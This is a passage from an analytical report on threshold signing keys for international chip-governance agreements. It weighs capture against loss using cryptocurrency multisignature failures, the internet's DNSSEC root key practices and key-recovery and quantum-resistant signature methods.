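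The second arrangement protects better against capture, because a dishonest supplier and a hostile bloc would together hold only five shares, one short of the threshold. The same trade-off applies to custodians. A neutral country that stored the only keys of A1, B1 and C1 would link three states that otherwise have little in common.

An agreement can require separate suppliers and custodians. The internet's naming system has a similar rule for the outside experts who help generate and use its root key. IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, says in *Trusted Community Representatives* that people directly affiliated with the organisations running the system can't serve. But no such rule can stop states from forming alliances. Holders that were independent when the negotiators chose k may be allies ten years later, and changing the threshold would then require signatures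 from the states whose alliance had made it unsafe.

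## What key losses and thefts in cryptocurrency show

The probabilities in the nine-holder example are invented, but cryptocurrency owners have used k-of-n rules for more than a decade. A *multisignature wallet* holds coins on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and releases them only when k of its n keys have signed. Some of these wallets hold hundreds of millions of dollars, so thieves have good reason to attack them. Their failures are often irreversible, as the failure of a signing rule would be for chips already in data centres.

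For each of seven cases, the table lists the rule and what actually had to go wrong. One case, the IACR election, involved votes rather than money.

| Case | Rule | At stake | What had to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, November 2017 | Chosen by each owner | About 514,000 ether, frozen | One shared piece of code |
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | About $620 million, stolen | One company's systems and an old permission |
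| Harmony, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | About $100 million, stolen | Two keys that one company stored |
| Multichain, May to July 2023 | Split key | About $130 million, then $107 million | One person's cloud account |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 signatures | About $1.5 billion, stolen | The software that showed signers what to sign |
| IACR, November 2025 | 3 of 3 | A month's votes | One trustee's key |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | $280–295 million, stolen | Two signers' judgement |

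### Keys captured through one company

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved coins between Ronin and Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, through a *bridge*, which locks coins on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. Nine servers called validators controlled the locked coins, and any five could approve a withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, attackers with five validators' keys withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital coin worth one dollar. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $620 million.

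Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the attackers deceived a Sky Mavis employee to get into the company's systems, which gave them four signatures. The fifth came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021, during a rush of new users, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

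Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and only a threshold of 5 could have withstood both their capture and their loss. At 4, a thief with the company's keys could have signed alone. At 6, the other five validators couldn't have signed without the company. But because of the forgotten permission, a thief could capture five validators, while an outage could still remove four. Withstanding both takes at least ten validators, so no threshold would have been safe with nine.

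Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of 5 because some validators had trouble keeping up with the blockchain, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). The company had permanently lowered the number of keys a thief needed in order to deal with a temporary fault. A group of states might be tempted to lower its threshold too if one ministry were always slow to sign.

On the day it discovered the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to 8 of 9 validators. The system could then tolerate only one missing validator, so a fault at Sky Mavis, which ran four, would have stopped all withdrawals. The company could tolerate this better than states could, because validators are servers and can be replaced quickly. Sky Mavis replaced all of its own within two days.

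Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators would help only if other organisations ran them. In the nine-holder example, the 1 in 30,000 chance of capture at a threshold of 5 of 9 assumed independent holders. If one company can produce five signatures by itself, the chance is at least the 5% assumed for that company alone.

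Sky Mavis had no system for noticing large withdrawals, and learned of the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. A secret firmware extension could go unnoticed for much longer, since no customer would find money missing. Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors to help reimburse users and reopened the bridge at the end of June. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

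Harmony, another blockchain, lost about $100 million from its bridge that June. Any two of five keys could move the funds, according to Mudit Gupta, security chief of the blockchain company Polygon (quoted in The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say*). In a statement reproduced by Security Affairs, Harmony said that it had encrypted each key twice and that no single machine could read more than one. The attacker still decrypted several. Although the keys were on different machines, Harmony stored them itself rather than dividing them among separate holders.

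The FBI attributed this theft to North Korea too. The bridge had still not reopened in June 2026, according to *Harmony Horizon Bridge 2022 exploit* in the Bridge Incident Registry, an unofficial list.

### One person behind every share

Multichain, which ran bridges between blockchains, kept the pieces of a split key on separate servers. In the Singapore High Court case *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), a customer claimed that Multichain's terms promised the servers were "incapable of one-person control".

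Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May 2023 and also took his devices. His colleagues then found that all the servers ran under his personal cloud account, which none of them could access, according to the company's statement in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). The signing threshold was therefore 1 of 1 in practice, whatever k and n were on paper.

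The arrest began as a loss but came to look more like capture. Zhaojun's sister let the team use his home computer, and they kept the service going for several weeks with login details stored on it. On 6 and 7 July, someone moved about $130 million out of the bridge. A few days later, according to the team's statement, summarised in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, the sister moved another $107 million to her own wallets to protect it. Police arrested her on 13 July.

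It is still unclear who made the July transfer of $130 million. Multichain's team attributed it to an unknown party, although Blockworks' *Multichain* presents the same statement as saying that Zhaojun and his sister were responsible. Michael Kong, who led the customer that sued Multichain, later told DL News that he had trusted the company's account too much. DL News thought the Singapore ruling supported his suspicions, but the judge said he was making no finding on them. The customer won by default because Multichain never appeared in court, and in July 2024 the judge set the award at about $2.2 million.

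The court wound the company up in May 2025, as ForkLog (2025) reported. That October, a New York judge ordered the issuer of USDC to keep $63 million of the stolen coins frozen, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025). Some digital coins therefore have an authority that can stop a thief from spending them. Chips would have such an authority only if their designers built it in, and whoever held that power could misuse it.

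Outsiders couldn't have discovered Multichain's weakness from its signatures, even if each key holder had used a separate public key. The parties to a chip agreement would have to find out who can enter each building, log in to each server and give orders to each custodian. If a small state paid an ally's defence contractor to run its signing module, it would look like an independent holder on the chips' list, but the ally might be able to use the small state's share as well as its own.

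### Signers who approved the wrong thing

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what they thought was a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. Their approval gave attackers control of one of the wallets, which held about $1.5 billion. The wallet required three signatures, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, and the authorized signers provided all three using the correct keys.

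On the day of the theft, the security firm Trail of Bits supposed in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that the attackers had taken over several signers' devices. An interim investigation soon pointed to the supplier of the wallet software instead. The attackers had apparently broken into the computer of one of the supplier's developers and changed what Bybit's signers saw, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Bybit stayed open and replaced the missing ether within days, largely through loans and purchases.

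Requiring more signatures would have done little good if the extra signers had relied on the same false display. Firmware approval has the same weakness, because key holders sign a hash, which no official can read. If nine ministries all used the same program to match hashes to firmware, an attacker who controlled that program could get nine valid signatures on the wrong file.

A state can protect itself by compiling the firmware from its source code on its own computers and comparing the hashes. This works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same file, which the designers would have to arrange. FlexHEG's open-source design would make such checks possible, though the checks wouldn't expose a flaw hidden in the source code.

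Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, is probably the closest case to a chip-key scheme. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could exercise administrative power over the whole platform, including its rules. Attackers gained that power on 1 April 2026 and emptied the platform's accounts. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from Solana* (Garcia, 2026) reported a loss of $280 million the next day, while Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) puts it at $295 million.

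The attackers had prepared for weeks. According to BlockSec (2026), a blockchain security company, they got two council members to sign harmful changes in advance, probably by disguising what the members were signing, and these approvals never expired. The council then changed its membership in a planned move to a new wallet. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol exploit* recounts that by the day before the theft, the attackers again had access to two of the five signers. Replacing keys had delayed the attackers, but they still had whatever access or influence had worked before.

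An attacker can deceive k holders one at a time. With separate keys, a signature that one holder gives in January is still valid in June, by which time the attacker may have collected the rest. Chip designers could prevent this by giving each firmware file an expiry date, after which chips refuse to install it.

The three council members who signed nothing couldn't have stopped the others, because blocking an approval under a 2-of-5 threshold takes four members. After the theft, the law firm Crowell & Moring recommended majority thresholds such as 3 of 5 or 4 of 7, along with a delay before an approval takes effect (*Drift Protocol Exploit*, 2026). We can roughly estimate what the higher thresholds would gain by using the invented risks from the nine-holder example, 10% for loss and 5% for capture.

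| Rule | Signing fails | Captors can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.02% |

Raising the threshold from 2 of 5 to 3 of 5 makes capture about 20 times less likely but failure about 19 times more likely. Both are less likely with 4 of 7 than with 3 of 5. These figures assume independent holders, so the real gain against deception would be smaller when several holders receive the same convincing message.

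A delay gives the other holders time to notice a bad approval and cancel it, if the chips have a rule for doing so. The delay also postpones urgent security patches. A further delay might not add much for states that already publish proposed updates a week before signing.

Drift suspended trading after the theft and, according to Drift (2026), was still preparing to relaunch in June. By then, the security firm Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

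### A freeze with every key intact

Parity Technologies supplied a multisignature wallet for Ethereum. To save space, it designed the wallets it released after 20 July 2017 to run code from one shared program. Parity had never finished setting that program up, and in November a user, apparently experimenting, made himself its owner and then deleted it. The owners of 587 wallets still had all their keys but could no longer move their coins. Early estimates put the coins' value at $150 million to $280 million.

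The law firm Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* reports that someone had warned Parity in August and recommended the step that would have prevented the accident.

Spare keys and a lower k would not have helped these owners. A researcher told Fortune (2017) that the coins could move again only after a *hard fork*, a change to the rules of the whole Ethereum network. Parity's four proposals included letting the creator of a deleted program put a new one in its place. Researchers warned in Hacking Distributed (2017) that a creator could then delete a working program on purpose and replace it with one that took its users' money. Ethereum's users never agreed on a rescue, and the coins stayed frozen.

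Ronin made a network-wide change without trouble in June 2022, before it reopened its bridge. Only a small group of validators had to install the change, and they shared an interest in getting the bridge running. Having so few validators had also made Ronin easy to rob. Parity's customers depended on a much larger community, many of whose members had lost nothing and worried about setting a precedent.

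Each chip has its own copy of the code that counts signatures, so nobody could disable every chip by deleting one program. But all the holders could unknowingly sign an update that broke the signature check, and every chip that installed it would then reject all later updates. Installing each release on a few chips first, and confirming that they still accept another signed update, would catch most such mistakes. Chip owners might also be less willing than Ethereum's users to accept a way around the signing rule, since any such method would weaken the agreement's protection against capture.

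### Lost keys

The clearest case of a lost share comes from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers. It held an election for three directors and four officers, with voting scheduled from 13 October to 14 November 2025. It used Helios, an online voting system that keeps votes encrypted, and gave each of three trustees one part of the key material for decrypting the result.

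The association required all three trustees to take part in counting the votes so that no two could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes, according to its announcement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. Then one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key. A week after voting was due to end, the association announced that nobody could count the votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association's members had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

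The association immediately started a new election, this time with a threshold of 2 of 3 and written procedures for looking after keys. Yung resigned as a trustee. The journalist Graham Turner reported that Michel Abdalla, the association's president, would replace him.

Under the new rule, two trustees can collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Commenters on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, raised this problem, and one of them proposed a 3-of-5 rule. Four trustees would have been enough, because a 3-of-4 rule stops two colluders and survives one lost key. The association may have preferred not to find a fourth trustee, or may have changed its mind about which risk was greater.

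IACR could change its threshold because its members could vote again. The lost key caused them some delay and embarrassment. States under a 9-of-9 rule could not start over in this way if a ministry lost its key. They also cannot assume that they would be more careful, since Yung is a distinguished cryptographer and each trustee had only one key to look after.

Comparable losses from multisignature wallets are hard to find. Perhaps the best known involves Prime Trust, an American company that held cryptocurrency for other firms. In December 2021 it found it couldn't open an old wallet, reportedly a multisignature one, because the devices needed to unlock it were missing. It bought replacement ether to cover customers' withdrawals, and the public learned of the loss only when the company collapsed in 2023.

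The shortage of cases doesn't prove that such losses are rare. A theft appears on the public ledger as a transfer, but a wallet whose owners have lost too many keys looks the same as one whose owners are saving. If the owner of a 2-of-3 wallet loses only one key, she can use the other two to move her coins to a new wallet without anyone else learning of the loss. The designers of Liquid and Rootstock, two networks connected to Bitcoin, took the danger of losing too many keys seriously enough to add emergency keys.

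Estimates for Bitcoin as a whole suggest that key loss is very common. *Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that people have lost the keys to about 4 million bitcoin, then worth around $26 billion, and puts thefts from exchanges at more than 980,000 bitcoin. A designer might conclude from these figures that loss is four times as dangerous as capture, and choose a low k.

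That would be a mistake, because neither figure separates multisignature wallets from ordinary ones, where losing one key means losing everything. The theft figure also counts only coins stolen from exchanges. Many of the lost coins probably date from Bitcoin's first years, when they were worth so little that people threw away old computers without checking them for coins.

*Uncovering Impact of Mental Models towards Adoption of Multi-device Crypto-Wallets* (Mangipudi, Desai and colleagues, 2023) also gives the figure of 4 million lost bitcoin, roughly 20% of all bitcoin mined, but seems to repeat the old estimate rather than make a new count. The paper associates these losses with wallets that keep the key in one place. It also notes that few people use wallets that divide the key, which is another reason why so few multisignature losses are on record.

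Mangipudi and colleagues also surveyed 357 wallet users. After watching two short explanatory videos, 54.7% were willing to switch to a wallet that divides the key among several devices. For the servers that would hold the pieces, 60.8% preferred a few reputable ones and 34.6% preferred a larger number. Governments choosing custodians might well also prefer a few reputable ones, but this concentrates the pieces. Thieves got most of the keys they used against Ronin by breaching one company's systems.

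### From companies to governments

Ronin's validators were online servers that approved withdrawals automatically at any hour. States would sign perhaps once a month, using offline modules, and their officials would have time to read what they were signing. An intruder would therefore find it harder to collect their keys through a network. Bybit, Drift and IACR are better guides for states, because people in those cases used their keys only occasionally, and the failures happened because they were misled or lost a key.

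Investigators have attributed the Ronin, Harmony, Bybit and Drift thefts to North Korean groups. The four cases are therefore weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they partly reflect one attacker repeating methods that had worked. They also show that a fairly poor state can capture enough shares to control a valuable system. Chip key holders would probably have much better security than a games company, but they would face richer intelligence services, and it is hard to say which difference matters more.

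Stolen signatures also take longer to exploit on chips than in a wallet. A thief can take coins within minutes, but forged firmware has to be installed on the chips, and owners who are warned in time can refuse it. A warning helps little against a state that forges firmware for its own data centres, because the state would install it willingly. If a chip does accept forged firmware, the thief could use it to replace the list of key holders, and the rightful holders then couldn't repair the chip with another update.

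Losing too many keys to sign would, however, do more harm with chips than with cryptocurrency. Frozen coins keep whatever value they have, and their owners can wait years for a way to recover them. If chips lock when their firmware expires, data centres would stop within months. A wallet owner's willingness to require every key is therefore poor evidence that states should do the same. Zhang and colleagues observe that unanimity may be the only acceptable rule when several people own an account equally. The major powers want a veto for a similar reason, but the account's owners risk only their own money.

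In most of these cases, the signers also worked for one company or at least wanted the same outcome. None of them withheld a signature to extract a concession, and no war or sanctions removed several at once. The closest thing to state interference was Zhaojun's arrest, which affected one man in one country. Designers can therefore learn a good deal from cryptocurrency about how a single attacker can compromise shares that look independent, but very little about how many governments might be absent, or refuse to sign, at the same time.

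## Restoring a lost share

Suppose a fire destroys C1's only signing module, but the state still exists and the other eight holders want it to vote again. C1 can recover its key if it kept a second copy or if custodians hold enough pieces to rebuild it. Otherwise, the other holders have to give C1 a new share. The method depends on whether the holders use one split key or nine separate keys.

| Repair | Who must cooperate | Does the public key stored on the chips change? | New route to capture |
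|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy | Only the state that lost its share | No | Stealing the copy |
| Recovery shares | The state and enough custodians | No | Capturing or deceiving those custodians |
| Repairing or resharing a split key | At least k surviving holders | No | Old shares that nobody erased |
| New list of separate keys | At least k surviving holders, and the owners of the chips | Yes | A false key on the new list, or stolen old keys on chips that missed the update |

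### A second copy

C1 would have to make the copy before the fire and keep it at another site. After the fire, it could load the copy into a new module and sign as before, without asking any other state.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which governs the key at the top of the internet's naming system, bars a new key from service until its copies have reached every site. If a courier loses track of a package carrying a copy, IANA treats the key as stolen. The chip agreement could likewise keep a state's public key off the chips until the copy of its private key is in place.

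Keeping a second copy of a share makes loss less likely but capture more likely, because a thief needs only one of the two. Suppose each copy independently has the 10% risk of loss and 5% risk of capture from the nine-holder example. A state then has a 1% chance of losing both copies, and with them its share, but a 9.75% chance that a thief gets at least one.

| Rule | Signing fails | Captors can sign |
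|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9, one copy each | 0.83% | 1 in 870,000 |
| 6 of 9, two copies each | 0.0001% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 7 of 9, two copies each | 0.008% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 8 of 9, two copies each | 0.34% | 1 in 15 million |

Keeping a second copy of each share makes capture almost 50 times more likely if the threshold stays the same. But it also lets the designers raise the threshold. Requiring 8 of 9 shares, with two copies of each, has a lower risk of both capture and losing the ability to sign than requiring 6 of 9 with one copy of each.

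Keeping a second copy of a share protects only against events that destroy one copy at a time, such as fires and faulty modules. A coup or sanctions would affect both copies at once. A copy in a data embassy abroad could survive an occupation, but the host country would have some power over it.

### Recovery shares

A state can also divide its key among custodians, such as central banks or neutral governments. Each custodian holds a recovery share, which carries no vote. After the fire, C1 buys a new module, convinces the custodians that it is the rightful owner, and collects enough recovery shares for the module to rebuild the key.

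The worst backup arrangement gives one custodian complete copies of all nine states' keys. That custodian can sign anything alone, because the chips require only six of the nine keys.

Suppose instead that each state divides its key among the same seven custodians, any five of whom can restore it. Five custodians can then rebuild all nine keys, so a thief can capture either six states or five custodians, whichever is easier. If each custodian has a 5% chance of capture, like the states, the chance that five or more are captured is 1 in 166,000. Adding this route makes capture of the scheme about six times as likely as before. If each custodian's risk is 2%, the chance falls to about 1 in 15 million, which adds little to the overall risk.

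The states could avoid this common weakness by choosing different custodians. Capturing five of C1's custodians would then yield only C1's vote. Alternatively, a state could encrypt its backup and give the custodians only pieces of the decryption key. They couldn't rebuild the signing key without also obtaining the backup, which the state would store elsewhere.

In *Horcruxes for Everyone*, Hörandner and Rabensteiner add a password that the custodians never learn, so that an impostor can't simply ask for the pieces. A state that forgot the password would lose its backup. They also sort custodians by legal system and industry, because a new law or a bug in widely used banking software could affect many of them at once. For a chip key with seven custodians, this would mean that no single legal system should cover five of them, or even three, because a government that blocked three could prevent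 recovery.

Rebuilding a key briefly puts all of it on one machine. *How to Back Up High-Value Secret Keys* (Garg, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup system that avoids this by having the custodians jointly produce the signature the owner needs. The result looks like any other signature under the owner's key. Each custodian has an online part and an offline part. Making a new backup involves only the online part, but recovery also requires the offline part, so an intruder can't recover a key through the network alone. The system also keeps checking that the custodians still have their pieces, which matters for a key that its owner may use only once a year.

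With 100 custodians, any 67 of whom can recover a key, making a backup took 10 seconds and recovery took less than 2 milliseconds. Computing time is therefore no reason to choose only a few custodians. Finding 100 custodians who are independent of one another and acceptable to rival states would be much harder. The system uses BLS signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge.

### Repairing and resharing a split key

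If the holders share one split key, the survivors can restore C1's piece themselves. The earlier 2-of-3 example, in arithmetic modulo 11, had a secret of 7 and pieces of 0, 4 and 8. If the third holder loses its 8, the other two can calculate it, because the pieces lie on a line and two points determine a line. The missing value is twice the second piece minus the first, or 8 − 0 = 8.

The first two holders agree on a random number, say 5, to hide their pieces from the third, which could otherwise calculate the secret. The first adds 5 to its part of the sum and sends 0 + 5 = 5. The second subtracts 5 from its part and sends 8 − 5 = 3. The third adds these to get 8 and learns nothing else.

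The repaired piece is identical to the lost one. This is fine if a fire destroyed the old piece, but if the module disappeared, whoever has it can still use the piece. In that case, the holders should change all the pieces, which cryptographers call *proactive refresh*. They add a random line that passes through zero, so the secret stays the same. With a line of slope 3, the pieces increase by 3, 6 and 9 to become 3, 10 and 6 (17 wraps round to 6). Doubling the first and subtracting the second still gives 7. Combining the old first piece with the new second piece gives the wrong answer, 1. In a real refresh, every holder contributes a random slope so that nobody knows the total.

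*Resharing* can also change k, n or the membership. Each of k old holders treats its own piece as a secret and divides it among the new group. Each new holder then combines what it receives into one new piece. Fewer than k old holders can't do this, because their pieces together contain no information about the key.

The public key stays the same, so the chips need no update. But this also means k old pieces can still rebuild the private key. To make the old set useless, the holders have to erase enough pieces that fewer than k remain, which under 6 of 9 means erasing at least four. One holder can't prove to another that it has erased its piece, since it could have made a copy.

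Resharing works better for a group that wants to protect itself from outsiders than for one whose members fear one another, because members can secretly keep their old pieces. Suppose the nine states reshare their key to raise the threshold from 6 to 8. Any six that kept their old pieces can still sign, and the chips will accept the signature. An expelled state that kept its old piece can also sign with five others that did the same.

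Refresh can help a great deal against outsiders. The Ethereum Foundation's guidance on institutional custody recommends it in case signing machines leak parts of their shares. If the nine holders refreshed every year and removed any intruder each time, thieves would have to capture six shares within one year. With the invented figures, their chance of success over a decade would fall from 1 in 870,000 to roughly 1 in 70 billion. The lower figure holds only if thefts are independent, and refresh wouldn't help against a flaw in a module that all nine states use.

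### A new list of separate keys

With separate keys, nobody else can reconstruct C1's lost key. C1 generates a new one, and at least k holders sign an update that replaces the old public key with the new one on the chips' list. Each chip checks this update under its existing rule.

The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates safely, has a well-tested version of this step. A computer that follows it stores a root file containing the trusted public keys and the threshold. It accepts a new root file only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it. The old signatures show that the change is authorized, and the new ones show that the new holders' keys work, which would catch cases where a ministry had sent the wrong public key or its module had already failed.

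A computer that has been switched off for a long time fetches each missing root file in order and checks it against the one before. It can use expired files only for this purpose. Chips would need a similar exception, or a chip that spent six months in a warehouse could never catch up. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses the framework with five root key holders, any three of whom can sign.

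Unlike resharing, a new list invalidates the old keys, but only on chips that have installed it. A chip in a hidden data centre may still have the old list. Anyone with six of the old keys could sign a different replacement list for that chip, so states should destroy their old keys and guard any they can't destroy.

The update that replaces C1's key has the same form as one that gives C1's vote to an impostor or an ally of bloc A. The holders who sign it therefore have to confirm that the new key belongs to C1, either through embassies or in person.

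### The internet's root key

The internet's naming system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. DNSSEC, a security extension, adds signatures so that nobody can substitute a false address. The root key-signing key is at the top of this system, and *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes it as the single trust anchor. Computers that check the signatures store the root key's public half, much as chips would store the holders' public keys. IANA has kept the private half working since 2010.

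Two facilities on opposite sides of the United States each have two security modules containing the key. Each facility has its own seven officers from outside the organisations that run the system, and three of them must be present to activate a module. Another seven people, the recovery holders, serve both facilities. Under the 2025 policy, any five recovery holders can unlock an encrypted backup of the key.

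IANA has not always described this threshold consistently. In the transcript of *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), from IANA's parent organisation, ICANN, the head of IANA, Kim Davies, said that four recovery holders were enough. The policy also groups the loss of two, three or four recovery shares, although a 5-of-7 rule survives the loss of only two. In an emergency, such a mistake could lead the operators to delay a repair until it was too late.

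The operator can bypass the officers' 3-of-7 rule in an emergency. Each officer has a physical key to a deposit box at the facility, and the smartcard that activates the module is inside the box. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344. If the officers can't arrive before the current signatures expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open while filming themselves. The officers therefore make it hard for the operator to use the key secretly, but they couldn't stop it from using the key openly. If one of several rival states hosted the modules, the others would be very unlikely to accept this arrangement.

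*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 proposal on the US government's website, divided the root key into fragments held by different operators. This would have been closer to a chip-key scheme than the system IANA runs today, in which one organisation operates both facilities.

The recovery holders have pieces of the decryption key but not the backup, so five of them can't sign anything without also getting into a facility. This is the second of the two safeguards suggested above for the nine states' custodians. But the backups sit in the same buildings as the modules, and as Davies pointed out, few disasters would ruin all four modules and spare the backups. He wondered whether it would be better to store backups elsewhere or build a third facility, although a third facility would also give attackers another target.

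#### Replacing people

IANA has made 19 replacements across the 21 positions since 2010, or roughly one per position every 17 years. Thirteen of the 14 officer positions and four of the seven recovery positions have changed hands. Most of these changes were orderly. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a departing recovery holder gives a sealed bag to a successor in front of witnesses, and the share inside stays the same.

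The security researcher Dan Kaminsky, one of the recovery holders, died in April 2021. His role required him to keep the location of his share secret, and neither IANA nor his family knew where it was. After many months of searching and legal formalities, the family traced it to a bank in New York, flew there from San Francisco and had his deposit box drilled. The share was still in the sealed bag he had received in 2010. David Lawrence took over the position in 2022.

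IANA still had six shares and needed only four or five, so it could in principle have issued a new set and ignored the missing one. But issuing a new set required all the recovery holders to meet in person, which the pandemic prevented. Restoring the root key from its backup would have taken fewer people than replacing one recovery share. Designers of a chip agreement should avoid requiring every holder to attend, because a holder's absence could both make new shares necessary and prevent them from being issued.

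IANA now asks each recovery holder to name an emergency contact. It treats a returned share as stolen if nobody can show where it has been. Recovery holders must also prove once a year that they still have their shares, but as of 2021 nobody had tested the smartcards themselves since 2010. Davies noted that the cards don't last for ever. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists a reissue of the recovery cards in April 2024.

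#### Replacing equipment

On 11 February 2020, the day before a planned signing ceremony, staff found a fault in one of the safes, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). A locksmith had to drill the safe open. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) recounts that this took two days instead of the expected few hours. The ceremony finished on the evening of 15 February. The delay did no harm because IANA holds each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers.

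A more serious problem was that the module's manufacturer was leaving the business in April 2023 without a successor product, as IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) reported. The modules can't export the key to another company's device, which protects it from thieves but also meant that IANA couldn't move it to new equipment. ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) concluded that changing the hardware required changing the root key too.

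Two weeks after the announcement, IANA generated a new key on the old type of module but never put it into service. It generated another in April 2024 on a different company's modules and plans to start signing with it in October 2026, three and a half years after the announcement. IANA had that much time because the old modules still worked. A state whose supplier had closed, or had stopped selling to it because of sanctions, would also have to start moving to a new key before its last module failed.

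The new root key spreads much as a new key list would. The old key signs the new one, and computers that follow the automatic procedure trust the new key after seeing it for 30 days. But CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* found that about 3.5% of the computers that report their keys still had IANA's original 2010 key years after IANA revoked it in 2019.

#### Signing through the pandemic

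In early 2020, travel restrictions threatened to keep the officers away from both facilities. IANA had chosen people from many countries to reduce the risk of losing several at once, but this spread now stopped them from meeting.

Four officers gave their credentials to IANA employees, who acted as their surrogates at the ceremony on 23 April, according to Kühne on the RIPE Labs website. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that only seven people were in the building, while the officers and the public watched online. Domain Incite reported that if no ceremony could take place by 19 June, the last resort was to stop signing the root.

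The arrangement worked, but for a time the employees of one organisation had enough credentials to activate the key, so the event that kept the officers away also weakened the protection against capture. The internet's users accepted this because they could watch and broadly trusted IANA, but states at war would have neither reason to accept it.

IANA also signed nine months of material instead of three, so that it wouldn't need another ceremony that year. It released each part only when it was due, and Pavez (2020) announced the handover of the last part in November. Chip key holders could sign extensions in advance in the same way. But whoever stored the extensions could use them to keep old rules in force after the holders had agreed on stricter ones, so the stored extensions would need as much protection as the keys.

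#### When the root key is gone

If IANA lost every module and every backup, it would generate a new key, publish it and ask the operators of the world's resolvers to install it, which they could do because they control their own computers. A chip that enforces an international agreement can't let its owner install a new list of key holders, because the owner could then name itself as the only holder. The root key's record is encouraging about how well a key can survive fires, deaths and broken locks, but its operators have always been able to replace the key as a last resort, and the chip's designers would have to rule that out.

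### Keys that resist quantum computers

Some of these repairs are harder with the quantum-resistant signatures that chips will probably need, because a signing scheme that works well for one signer may be difficult to divide among several.

The US National Security Agency recommends two schemes for signing firmware, LMS and XMSS, which rely only on hash functions. In both, the private key is a large set of one-time keys, and signing two different messages with the same one can let an attacker forge signatures. A restored backup is dangerous if it lacks an up-to-date record of which one-time keys the holder has used. For this reason, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard forbids modules from exporting the private key, which rules out both a second copy and ordinary recovery shares. Instead, a state can give separate branches of one-time keys to several modules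 at the start, all under the same public key. Running out is not a concern, since a set of 1,024 keys would last a monthly signer 85 years.

Splitting such a key among nine states is awkward because hash functions don't preserve the simple sums that threshold Schnorr relies on. Known workarounds generally need either a trusted dealer to prepare large tables in advance or a slow joint computation.

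The mathematics of ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard, is better suited to shared signing, but the signer has to discard many attempts that would leak information about the private key. A group has to check the attempts together without revealing them. Designs from 2025 can do this, but the most practical was meant for about six signers at most, and those for larger groups need heavier joint computation. NIST has invited cryptographers to submit threshold schemes, including quantum-resistant ones, but the call is meant to collect reference designs and has not yet produced a standard that a chip maker could adopt.

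The nine states could still use separate ML-DSA keys. A chip would check six ordinary signatures, which total about 28 kilobytes even at the largest standard size and add little to a firmware file. Each state could also still use recovery shares, because ML-DSA generates the whole private key from a random 32-byte seed. A state can divide this seed by Shamir's method if it is willing to rebuild the key inside one module after a loss. The quantum threat therefore mainly affects joint signing and resharing, which strengthens the case for separate keys.

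### Repairing before too few holders remain

Resharing a split key and signing a new key list both require k holders, so with a 6-of-9 threshold neither is possible after a fourth loss. The table shows how the number of holders able to sign changes over an invented sequence of losses, starting with the fire at C1.

| Event | No repair | C1 replaced in February | C1 replaced, then rule changed to 4 of 6 in April |
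|---|---|---|---|
| January: C1's only module burns | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| February | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| March: war cuts off bloc B | 5, too few | 6 | 6 |
| May: A2's module fails | 4, too few | 5, too few | 5, one to spare |

In January, the loss of C1's key seems minor, because eight holders remain and they could approve a replacement even if two of them refused to sign. If they don't replace it, the war in March leaves only five holders. C1 can still generate a new key immediately, and all five can agree to accept it, but existing chips will not accept it without a sixth signature. Signing resumes only if a state from bloc B returns or someone recovers a lost key.

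If they replace C1 in February, six holders remain in March, and each can veto any further repair. The six could all agree to change the rule to 4 of 6, which would let them survive A2's loss in May. However, this would also let bloc B's rivals legally remove it from the list and take its votes while the war keeps it from objecting. Bloc A could then sign anything with the help of one state from bloc C.

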